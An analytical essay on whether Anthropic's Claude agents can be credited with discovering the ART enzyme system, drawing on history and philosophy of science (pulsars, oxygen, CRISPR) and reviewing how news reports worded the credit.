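Feng Zhang was the most favourable of these specialists, calling the find "genuinely intriguing" and, according to 张, praising the agents for contributing to biological discovery. "Contributing" leaves room for other contributors and for later steps. In an interview with MIT News, Zhang said his laboratory aims to explore natural diversity "to find new biological mechanisms" and put them to use. By that measure, ART is a promising place to look for a mechanism.

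### Anthropic's reason for using the word

Anthropic has not published a definition of discovery. Its post comes closest in the opening argument that many revolutionary discoveries "started with a scientist noticing something odd" in nature. Anthropic then describes Claude noticing something odd, which in effect puts Claude in the position of that scientist.

The verb "started" is a problem here, because if a discovery starts when someone notices something odd, an oddity that nobody has explained is only the start of one. In one of the post's own examples, restriction enzymes launched the biotechnology industry after researchers realised they could use them to cut DNA at chosen places and splice genes from one organism into another. That realisation was separate from finding the enzymes in bacteria. Yoon and colleagues likewise write that many earlier finds "began with a researcher inspecting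 sequences".

Other sciences also use "discovered" as Anthropic does, to mean finding that something exists. A zoologist who finds an undescribed beetle has discovered a species, even if nobody knows what it eats. Astronomers say that Jocelyn Bell discovered pulsars in 1967, although physicists did not settle on rapidly spinning neutron stars as the explanation until the following year. Anthropic could defend its title the same way, by saying that Claude discovered a family of genetic systems, not a biological mechanism.

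That defence would be reasonable if the same post didn't also compare ART to three foundations of modern biotechnology, each famous for what people learned to do with it. A reader who sees "discovers" next to "CRISPR" will probably take it to mean more than identifying a new system. The summary attached to the current version of Anthropic's post uses a plainer verb: agents "found an enzyme system whose function is still unknown".

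### "Breakthrough or bust"

James O'Donnell objected to the question itself in *When can we say AI made a scientific discovery?*, which *MIT Technology Review* published on 28 September 2026 and, two days later, in Japanese as *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ* (2026). He asks the reader to imagine looking through a library of millions of DNA sequences. Finding a strange sequence that encodes an interesting enzyme might be one step towards a breakthrough, but somebody would then have to work out what the enzyme does, and eventually how to make it do something useful. He points out that the agents had not even found a new sequence, only an uncatalogued pattern around a known enzyme.

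According to *Media Monitor*, O'Donnell mainly argues that AI companies have made the debate worse by insisting that their systems make discoveries themselves. Narrowing 200,000 candidates to a few worth exploring is legitimate scientific work, and a general-purpose chatbot's ability to do it is notable. But once people ask whether Claude itself made a discovery, the only possible answers seem to be "breakthrough or bust". If they decide it was a bust, the work of narrowing the field gets no recognition.

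The coverage of ART partly supports this. Harrington responded to a claim of discovery with a post setting out what a real discovery would need, and most of the argument since has been about whether ART qualifies. Far fewer people have asked how good the other 18 reports were. The article concluded that the agents had helped with grunt work and had not made a discovery.

O'Donnell saw the same pattern in mathematics, where OpenAI's agents had solved a million-dollar problem earlier that month. *Scientific American* then asked whether it was the problem that really mattered. Once someone has checked a mathematical proof, only its importance is left to argue about, but biologists still have to argue about whether the ART finding is right as well as how much it matters.

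O'Donnell also argues that companies should present AI as a tool. The history of pulsars shows why this description works less well when an agent decides what is worth noticing.

Bell was a doctoral student at Cambridge, working with a radio telescope that her supervisor, Antony Hewish, had designed. The telescope's recorder produced about 30 metres of paper chart a day, which she read by eye. She noticed a small patch of what she called "scruff" that looked like neither a known source nor ordinary interference, and she went back to it. We call the telescope and the recorder tools, but not Bell, because she judged that the scruff deserved attention.

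The agent that stopped at a row of repeats played a part closer to Bell's than to the telescope's. O'Donnell's argument therefore fails for that step, if nothing in the prompt or the harness told the agent to look for arrays. The argument holds for the routine sorting and for the project as a whole, since people, programs and agents produced the new knowledge about ART together.

Bell's example supports Anthropic's critics in another respect. She did not stop after noticing the scruff. She helped to record the signal at higher speed, which revealed its regular pulses, and later found a second source in another part of the sky, which made an artificial signal much less likely. The agent did count the repeats and search the literature, but people planned and led most of the confirmation. (Credit for pulsars was contentious too: Hewish shared the 1974 Nobel Prize in Physics with Martin Ryle,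 and Bell was left out.)

### Whether a machine can be a discoverer at all

Some philosophers would reject the comparison with Bell, however well the agent had done. In *Epistemic Gaps and the Attribution of (AI) Discovery*, Duede and Friedman describe a position they call cognitivism, according to which a discoverer must exercise certain mental capacities, such as competence, awareness of one's own thinking, or an understanding that extends across many subjects. Cognitivists argue that AI systems lack these capacities and so cannot discover anything.

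A cognitivist could accept every statement in Anthropic's report and still deny that Claude discovered ART. Better logs wouldn't change this, because they record what the agent did rather than what it understood. The signals that respond to repeated DNA wouldn't either, because detecting repetition doesn't require understanding biology. On this view, the discoverer would have to be a person, perhaps the first reviewer who read the agent's report and understood why it mattered.

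That result is odd, because most biologists would credit a first-year student who wrote the same report after the same steps with finding the system. They wouldn't first test how well the student understood the rest of molecular biology. Duede and Friedman reject cognitivism and argue that discovery depends on successfully negotiating epistemic gaps, which are roughly gaps in what people know.

Their approach would allow Claude to be a discoverer, but it doesn't automatically make ART a discovery. Claude helped produce the first published description of this arrangement of genes and repeats. The larger question of what the arrangement is for is no closer to being answered, and answering it wouldn't settle the philosophical question of whether a machine can be a discoverer, or vice versa.

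### Discovering that something exists, and what it is

The American historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn offered an alternative to calling a finding either a breakthrough or a bust. In two 1962 works, the *Science* article *The Historical Structure of Scientific Discovery* and the book *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, he argued that discovering a new kind of phenomenon means recognising "both that something is and what it is". The two parts can happen years apart and involve different people, so such a discovery may have no exact date or single discoverer.

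Kuhn's main example was oxygen. The Swedish apothecary Carl Wilhelm Scheele made the gas first, in the early 1770s, but published later than his rivals. Joseph Priestley collected it in England in 1774 and thought it was a gas he already knew. The next year he decided that it was ordinary air with less phlogiston, a substance that chemists then believed burning materials released. In Paris, Antoine Lavoisier first thought it was a purer form of air, but by 1777 he had concluded that it was a distinct gas and a main component of the atmosphere. Kuhn dated the discovery of oxygen to between 1774 and 1777 but would not name an exact day.

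He also pointed out that possessing the gas can't be enough, because everyone who ever bottled air has held some oxygen. ART's sequences were likewise in databases before anyone described them. Whoever sequenced those phages had the array in a file, but they didn't discover it if they didn't notice it. This is a good reason to give real credit for noticing. If its records support Mestre's account, the Copenhagen team would be in a position like Scheele's, having recognised the system earlier but published too late to get formal priority.

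Anthropic has shown that ART exists, and its scientists have also detected the array's short RNAs. In Kuhn's terms, they have established that something is there and partly described what it is.

It is hard to say how complete the description must be. Lavoisier was wrong about important things, including the idea that oxygen makes acids acidic, but chemists still credit him with explaining the gas. Harrington's standard also needs to allow for imperfect explanations. If a laboratory showed that ART helps phages take over a host cell but couldn't say exactly how, most biologists would probably accept that it had worked out what the system does.

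Kuhn's analysis fits ART imperfectly. He was writing about discoveries that existing theory had not predicted, and by "anomalies" he meant observations that violated scientists' expectations. Yoon and colleagues use the word for features outside the set that a pipeline looks for. No theory of biology rules out an enzyme beside a row of repeats, and by 2026 biologists knew of several. So far ART looks like an addition to what Kuhn called normal science, the routine work of filling in an accepted picture, though results about its function could change that.

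### The 25 years it took to discover CRISPR

CRISPR is a good test of Kuhn's analysis because the stages of its discovery have clear dates and because Anthropic chose to compare ART with it. The table lists those stages beside the equivalent steps for ART.

| Year | What researchers did with CRISPR | Equivalent for ART |
|---|---|---|
| 1987 | Yoshizumi Ishino and colleagues at Osaka University reported five odd repeats beside a gene in *E. coli* | Done |
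| 2000 | Francisco Mojica's group in Alicante recognised similar repeats in about 20 microbes | Done, in jumbo phages |
| 2002 | Ruud Jansen and colleagues found the *cas* genes beside the repeats and introduced the name CRISPR; another group detected short RNAs from such repeats | Done |
| 2005 | Three groups in Spain and France reported that spacers match the DNA of phages and other invaders | Not done |
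| 2007 | Scientists at the food company Danisco showed that the spacers give bacteria immunity | Not done |
| 2012 | Two groups showed that Cas9 cuts DNA at sites chosen by the researchers | Not done |
| 2013 | Zhang's and George Church's laboratories published edits to the DNA of human cells | Not done |

The CRISPR experiments published in 2012 cut DNA in test tubes, and editing in human cells followed in January 2013, though people often give 2012 as the year of CRISPR editing.

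On this scale, ART is about where CRISPR was in 2002. Anthropic has an array that recurs across related genomes, a gene that goes with it, a set of short RNAs and a name. That is well ahead of where Ishino's group was in 1987, when they described one stretch of DNA in one bacterium and said its biological significance was unknown. Researchers took about 15 years to get from there to the same stage with CRISPR. Most of the difference in speed is due to better data and equipment, though, and Claude can't take credit for that. In 1987 nobody had sequenced a complete bacterial genome, so Ishino's group had nothing like today's databases to search.

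The next step, in 2005, is the most relevant to what Claude might still contribute, because it required no new laboratory work. Mojica compared about 4,500 spacers with the sequences in public databases. Only 88 of them, about 2%, resembled anything known. But roughly two-thirds of those matched viruses or mobile pieces of DNA that could infect the microbe carrying the spacer, which was enough to suggest an immune system.

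An agent could do a similar comparison for ART in an afternoon. If the parts that differ from one ART unit to the next matched the genes of the phage's host, or the DNA of rival phages, this would be the first real clue to the system's purpose. If Claude found that clue, it would be harder to say that machines find things and people explain them. Claude would also come much closer to meeting Harrington's standard, although somebody would still have to test the idea in the lab, as Danisco's scientists did. They exposed *Streptococcus thermophilus*, a bacterium used to make yogurt and cheese, to phages and found that the survivors had gained new spacers. They then showed that adding or removing spacers changed which phages the bacteria could resist.

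CRISPR's history also shows that guesses about function based on gene layout can be wrong. In 2002 Kira Makarova, Eugene Koonin and colleagues, who were among the best specialists in the field, studied many of the *cas* genes and wrongly inferred from the genes' sequences and positions that they formed a DNA repair system. The same researchers later helped to work out what the genes do. Anthropic makes a similar but looser inference when it suggests that ART may belong with systems that cut, copy or paste DNA.

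Biologists could date the discovery of CRISPR to 1987, when researchers reported the repeats, to the years from 2005 to 2007, when researchers worked out their purpose, or even to 2012, the year of the work that the Nobel committee honoured. The date depends on what they mean by "discovery". Harrington's use of the word best fits 2005 to 2007, while Anthropic's best fits 1987. Anthropic's post also supports the 1987 date, since it says that CRISPR "was first noticed as an unusual repeat sequence".

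But people remember Ishino's paper because of what happened 20 years later. Other researchers have reported strange repeats that led to no further findings, and nobody writes histories of those reports. Anthropic called ART a discovery before anyone could know whether it was important, and its status may also depend on work that hasn't happened yet. If ART turns out to be an important system, biologists will probably call the September 2026 report its discovery without much argument. They will have no reason to settle the question if ART turns out to do very little.

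### When the searcher picks the criteria

In 2023, researchers used an algorithm to find far more unexplained systems than Claude has found, and nobody proposed crediting the algorithm with their discovery. *Uncovering the functional diversity of rare CRISPR-Cas systems with deep terascale clustering* (Altae-Tran, Kannan and colleagues, 2023) introduced the algorithm, FLSHclust, which sorts enormous numbers of protein sequences into groups of similar ones. Zhang, Koonin and Makarova were co-authors.

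The difficulty with such sorting is the number of comparisons. Comparing every sequence with every other takes about *N*²/2 comparisons for *N* sequences, or 5 × 10¹⁷ for a billion. FLSHclust uses locality-sensitive hashing, which gives each sequence short labels in such a way that similar sequences are likely to share one. The program then compares mainly sequences with a label in common. The work grows roughly in proportion to *N* log *N*, which for a billion sequences is about 3 × 10¹⁰, some 17 million times smaller. (These figures show how the two methods scale; they are not running times.)

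Altae-Tran and colleagues built FLSHclust into a pipeline to search for genes linked to CRISPR, and used it to find 188 kinds of gene module that nobody had reported before. No person could have done that sorting by hand, but they still wrote in the abstract that "we" identified the modules, as most readers would have expected.

The authors had decided that a gene was interesting if it kept turning up near CRISPR, and the program applied that rule. They could have described a successful result before the search began, but not which genes it would contain. Zhang's laboratory also chose the criterion for the computer search that found TIGR-Tas. According to MIT News, the team started from the part of the Cas9 protein that binds the RNA guide and searched for that structural feature.

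Altae-Tran and colleagues also went further than Anthropic has with ART. They tested several of the new systems in the laboratory and adapted some of them for editing genomes. But they left most of the 188 modules without a known function and still called their search a "CRISPR discovery pipeline". Specialists in genome mining therefore already use "discovery" for finding systems that nobody has explained, so Anthropic was not inventing a new meaning. Harrington's definition is defensible, but it's stricter than everyday usage in his field.

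People also set the starting criterion for Claude's search by asking for new RTs. Within that limit, the agents decided what made a candidate interesting, and one of them decided that a row of repeats did. According to Anthropic's account, nobody had written down a rule that ART satisfied. A useful test is whether the researchers could have stated such a rule before the search, using only their own instructions. They could have done so for the 188 modules, but for ART they could have said "an unusual RT", which would not have picked out the array.

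Altae-Tran and colleagues got credit for choosing a good search criterion. If the searcher picks the criterion, some of that credit should go to the searcher. This is the best argument that Claude did more than FLSHclust, even though Claude found fewer systems and nobody has yet explained the system it is famous for.

The same freedom makes the result less reliable until someone confirms it. A researcher who fixes a rule in advance can estimate how often chance would satisfy it. An agent that decides what counts as odd after looking at the data can nearly always find something, because large databases are full of coincidences. Suppose each of the 949 sessions had a 1% chance (an invented figure) of finding a striking but meaningless pattern. Together they would have found nine or ten, and each might have prompted an excited report.

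ART mostly avoids this problem because the array recurs beside related enzymes in different phages, and the RNA measurements don't depend on the agent's first impression. Without that follow-up, "spectacular" would have been only an agent's opinion. An agent that chooses its own criteria earns more credit for noticing a finding, but it also depends more on whoever confirms it.

In 2009, Ross King and colleagues had already credited a machine with more than a search. Their robot, Adam, proposed which yeast genes encode certain enzymes, then planned and ran experiments to test its proposals. They presented the results as new knowledge that the machine had produced with little human help, and they checked some of them by hand. Adam worked within a model of yeast metabolism that people had built, so it had much less freedom than Claude to decide what was interesting. But it assigned functions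 to genes and tested its own ideas, so by Harrington's standard its results, though small, have a better claim to be discoveries than ART does.

### Five acts in one word

Much of the dispute comes from using "discovery" for at least five different acts: posing the question, noticing something, recognising that it is new, confirming that it is real and explaining it. The table shows who did each for CRISPR and for ART.

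| Act | CRISPR | ART |
|---|---|---|
| Posing the question | Nobody at first, because Ishino's group was studying the gene next door | Anthropic's scientists, who asked for new RTs |
| Noticing | Ishino's group | A Claude agent; earlier, by Mestre's account, his team |
| Recognising novelty | Ishino's group, and later Mojica, who saw that the repeats formed a widespread family | The agent, after comparing known families and searching the literature; then Anthropic's scientists |
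| Confirming | Several groups, which found the same pattern in other microbes and detected its RNAs | Anthropic's scientists, with Claude writing the code for the analysis |
| Explaining | The three groups of 2005, then Danisco's scientists | Nobody |

The question was narrower for ART than for CRISPR, which nobody was looking for. But it was still broad and didn't contain the answer, so the agent deserves credit for noticing something nobody had asked about.

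Credit for recognising the array as new is the most open to revision. If Mestre's records prove accurate, the agent still noticed the array and Anthropic's scientists still confirmed its RNAs, but neither was the first to recognise it as new.

Harrington uses "discovery" to mean explaining, and anyone can try to explain ART. A laboratory outside Anthropic and the University of Copenhagen could start tomorrow with the published sequences. None of the scientists who explained the *E. coli* repeats in 2005 and 2007 had written the 1987 paper on them.

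## Wording the credit: how news reports did it

Many people will have read only a headline and a sentence or two about ART, which leaves journalists little room to explain who found it. The table lists eight prominent reports in date order, with the Chinese and Spanish wording translated.

| Date | Report | Wording of the credit |
|---|---|---|
| 23 September | Constantin, The Next Web | Claude "found" the system, and "its job is still unknown" |
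| 24 September | Reuters | Anthropic says Claude "helped discover" it |
| 26 September | The Express Tribune, from Anadolu | Anthropic says Claude "discovered" it |
| 27 September | *The New York Times*, in The Irish Times a day later | Did the AI "really" make a discovery "on its own"? |
| 28 September | 张, *Science and Technology Daily* | AI agents "autonomously discover" it |
| 29 September | Bassi, *Smithsonian* | Anthropic says its AI discovered it, "mostly on its own" |
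| 30 September | Martínez Ron, elDiario.es | A biologist suspects that AI has stolen his ideas |
| 8 October | Hunt, CNN | A "Claude-led" discovery, in quotation marks |

### The first four days

Reuters chose the most modest verb, "help", for both its headline and its first sentence, which reported that Anthropic "said its Claude model helped discover" the system. Anthropic had claimed that Claude "autonomously discovered" it. The editors were presumably being careful, but they attributed to the company a weaker claim than it had made. Someone who read only that sentence wouldn't have known that Anthropic was claiming near-independence for its model, which people were arguing about a few days later. The wording also doesn't specify whom Claude helped.

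Anadolu handled the same problem better. The first sentence of its report, as published in The Express Tribune, attributes to Anthropic the claim that Claude "autonomously identified" the system, and the second adds the company's caution that nobody has determined the system's function. The rest of the division of labour comes later, with the researchers' prompt in the fourth paragraph, the earlier identification of the enzyme in the ninth, and the human scientists' experiments in the twelfth of fifteen.

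The French technology site Clubic credited the discovery in three ways within one article. The headline of Rahmoune (2026), *Claude (Anthropic) aurait aidé à découvrir un nouveau système enzymatique inédit*, uses the conditional, which French journalists use for claims they haven't confirmed, so it means roughly that Claude "is said to have helped". The summary under the headline credits Anthropic with the discovery. A separate one-line summary attached to the article describes Claude as mobilising 950 agents, implying that it commanded them. The agents were copies of Claude that Anthropic's staff deployed.

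Newspapers often write their own headlines for agency stories, so the wording can differ even when the source is the same. On 23 September, CR Hoy in Costa Rica ran AFP's story as *Anthropic presenta descubrimientos biológicos impulsados por IA* (2026), "Anthropic presents biological discoveries driven by AI", though Anthropic had presented only one discovery. Two days later, ABC Color in Paraguay ran an AFP story as *Anthropic presenta un nuevo sistema enzimático descubierto con ayuda de su IA* (2026). This headline credited the AI only with helping, and the summary called the find preliminary.

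Constantin's verb, "found", has an advantage over all of these because a biologist who thinks a discovery requires an explanation can still agree that an agent found something.

### After Mestre spoke

*The New York Times* framed the credit as a question on 27 September, when it published Mario Rodríguez Mestre's objection. The phrase "on its own" in the headline could refer to doubt about whether Anthropic's scientists had steered the agents, or about whether Claude had picked up the idea from a user. The photo caption in *The Irish Times* makes the second meaning more likely, because it describes a Copenhagen expert whose team had shared its research with Claude. A reader who saw only the headline could easily have assumed the first.

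张's article went online the next morning in Beijing and doesn't mention Mestre, which is understandable given the timing. Its headline omits "Anthropic says", though the first sentence cites the company's website. The headline also calls the system unknown, while the first sentence more cautiously calls it not fully characterised.

Bassi's article followed a day later. Its headline credits Anthropic with the discovery, but the standfirst credits the AI, calling the work "a major advancement" because the AI made the discovery "mostly on its own". The magazine doesn't attribute this claim to anyone, although it is close to Dario Amodei's description of the work and Mestre had already questioned Claude's independence. The photo caption is more balanced because it describes researchers prompting the agents.

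The change is easiest to see at Anadolu. In its English headline on 26 September, the agency used "says" to attribute to Anthropic the claim that Claude discovered the system. Two days later its Turkish headline referred to the system that Claude "was announced" to have discovered, and by October it had put "discovered" in quotation marks. Anadolu didn't assert the discovery itself in any of the three headlines, but the quotation marks signal more doubt than "says" did.

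Other outlets made Mestre the subject. In Martínez Ron's headline, Mestre suspects that AI stole his ideas, and the word *también* ("also") presents him as one of several people with such a complaint. The standfirst puts "revolutionary" in quotation marks and describes the scientific community as in shock and calling for action. That description is sweeping, given that Feng Zhang, one of the field's best-known members, had praised the find.

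*MIT Technology Review* headlined its sceptical article with a general question about when people can say that AI made a scientific discovery. Newsroom America gave its summary a more combative headline, *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim*. The attached description attributes the view that the find was routine work to biologists, but in the text this judgement is the magazine's. The summary also credits the agents with "laboratory grunt work", which they certainly didn't do.

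Hunt's headline for CNN puts "Claude-led" in quotation marks, but not "CRISPR-like discovery". This distances CNN from Amodei's account of who led the work, but not from the claim that there was a discovery. In the summary, by contrast, Anthropic's laboratory used agents to discover "an unusual pattern of DNA", which makes the laboratory the discoverer and the agents its tools. The summary also describes the finding more precisely than most of the coverage does.

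On the same day, Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* (2026) was accurate without quotation marks. According to the Argentine article's full headline, Claude found a genetic structure of unknown function and Anthropic is trying to decipher it in its laboratory. The standfirst mentions scientists' tests and the controversy. It also describes the rival researchers as studying "those same structures" since 2022, which is doubtful because Mestre's quoted remarks give that date for the enzymes and a later, vaguer one for the repeats.

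### Whom the reporters had asked

Most of the early reports relayed Anthropic's announcement. ABC Color said more directly than most that independent scientists had not yet reviewed the work. This is more informative than "Anthropic says", which could also introduce a result that outsiders had confirmed.

Anadolu and 张 both include a favourable comment from Zhang, who had read Anthropic's material. His is an outside opinion, but neither article indicates that its reporter interviewed him, and neither quotes a sceptic. 张's article ends with a comment on the future of AI in science. The first sentence of that comment is nearly a translation of the opening sentence of Anthropic's post, but has no attribution.

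*The New York Times* and CNN did more reporting of their own. The *Times* quoted Mestre and Seth Shipman, and CNN quoted Mestre and Aaron Engelhart. Shipman and Engelhart are more useful as independent sources, since Mestre and Anthropic are the two sides of the dispute.

Anthropic told the *Times* that it had not trained Claude on user transcripts, and other outlets then repeated the denial. Newsroom America's summary shortened it to "Anthropic denies this" and added that Mestre had decided to stop using Claude anyway. Readers of that summary can't tell exactly what the company denied, and the wording is important for judging whether a leak was possible.

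### Errors that recurred

The most common error was to treat a known enzyme as new. The News International's *Anthropic reveals how Claude AI helped discover novel CRISPR-like enzyme* (2026) is an example. Anthropic wrote "novel enzyme system", and dropping "system" changes the claim from a new arrangement to a new enzyme. The Express Tribune reports that earlier studies of a jumbo phage had already identified the enzyme. The phrase "CRISPR-like enzyme" is also wrong, because the resemblance to CRISPR is in the repeats, not the enzyme.

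Several outlets also presented ART as a gene-editing tool, or nearly one. The Colombian magazine Semana went furthest in *Dario Amodei dio anuncio que sorprende al mundo* (2026), whose full headline said Claude had found something that would change how people modify DNA. In India, Kanchwala's *Anthropic's Claude Discovers New Enzyme System* (2026) reported that the system's natural role "remains unclear", but its headline said the system "Could Rewrite The Future Of Gene Editing". The word "could" makes that claim almost impossible to prove wrong, but doesn't show how likely it is. Amodei had encouraged such headlines by raising the possibility himself, though Anthropic had also cautioned that nobody had established whether ART can edit genes.

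*Anthropic AI Is Teaching Itself Biology. Now It's Made Its First Discovery* (2026), a digest item from the Society of Environmental Journalists (SEJ), contains a related mistake. Its summary describes enzymes that "work in a new way", but nobody has yet shown that they work at all. The headline also credits the AI with the discovery, while the summary credits biologists who used AI. "Teaching itself" is wrong too, because Anthropic has a team that trains Claude in biology.

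Two reports imply that the agents read the sequences closely, though ordinary programs must have done nearly all of the comparing. Kanchwala describes 950 agents "combing through" more than 200,000 sequences for 21 hours, and Perfil says they analysed all of them.

The word "stolen" did the most damage to the other side of the argument. The Turkish newspaper Sabah put it in quotation marks and called it an allegation, and Martínez Ron's headline uses "suspects". These qualifications are correct, but Mestre hasn't made the accusation they qualify. "Biologist asks whether his chats influenced Claude's find" would be fairer to Anthropic and closer to what Mestre said.

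### Three headlines rewritten

The next table compares three of these headlines with the evidence and gives a rewrite of each. Each rewrite names the searcher and the people who directed and tested the work, and notes that the system's function is unknown.

| Original | What the record supports | What it doesn't support, or what is missing | Rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kanchwala: Claude discovers a system that "Could Rewrite The Future Of Gene Editing" | An agent noticed the array beside the enzyme's gene | Nobody has tested ART for gene editing; no people; no mention of the unknown function | Claude agents find CRISPR-like repeats of unknown function in viruses; Anthropic's scientists directed the project and ran the tests |
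| The News International: Claude "helped discover novel CRISPR-like enzyme" | "Helped", because people did part of the work; the repeats resemble CRISPR | The enzyme was known and isn't CRISPR-like; no mention of the unknown function | Claude agents link known virus enzyme to unexplained DNA repeats; Anthropic scientists directed project and ran tests |
| 张: AI agents "autonomously discover" an unknown enzyme system | The agents searched without intervention, by Anthropic's account | People directed the follow-up and did the lab work; others knew the enzyme | Claude agents searched alone, Anthropic says, and found enzyme system of unknown function; scientists directed follow-up and tests |

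Only the last rewrite includes "Anthropic says", next to the claim that the agents searched alone. Attribution in a headline matters most for that claim, because it still depends on the company's word.

The rewrites deliberately avoid calling the system new, so they would remain accurate if Mestre produced dated records showing that his team saw it first. "Find" would also remain accurate if people later decided that ART doesn't deserve to be called a discovery.

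The rewrites are duller than the originals and, at 17 to 19 words, long for a headline, although Kanchwala's full headline has 20. An editor with room for only ten words could use "Claude agents find viral enzyme system whose function is unknown" and credit the scientists in the article's first sentence: "Anthropic's scientists chose the type of enzyme to search for, directed the later analysis and ran the laboratory tests." Reports published from 27 September also needed a second sentence: "A Copenhagen biologist says his team had already found the same system but had not published it."
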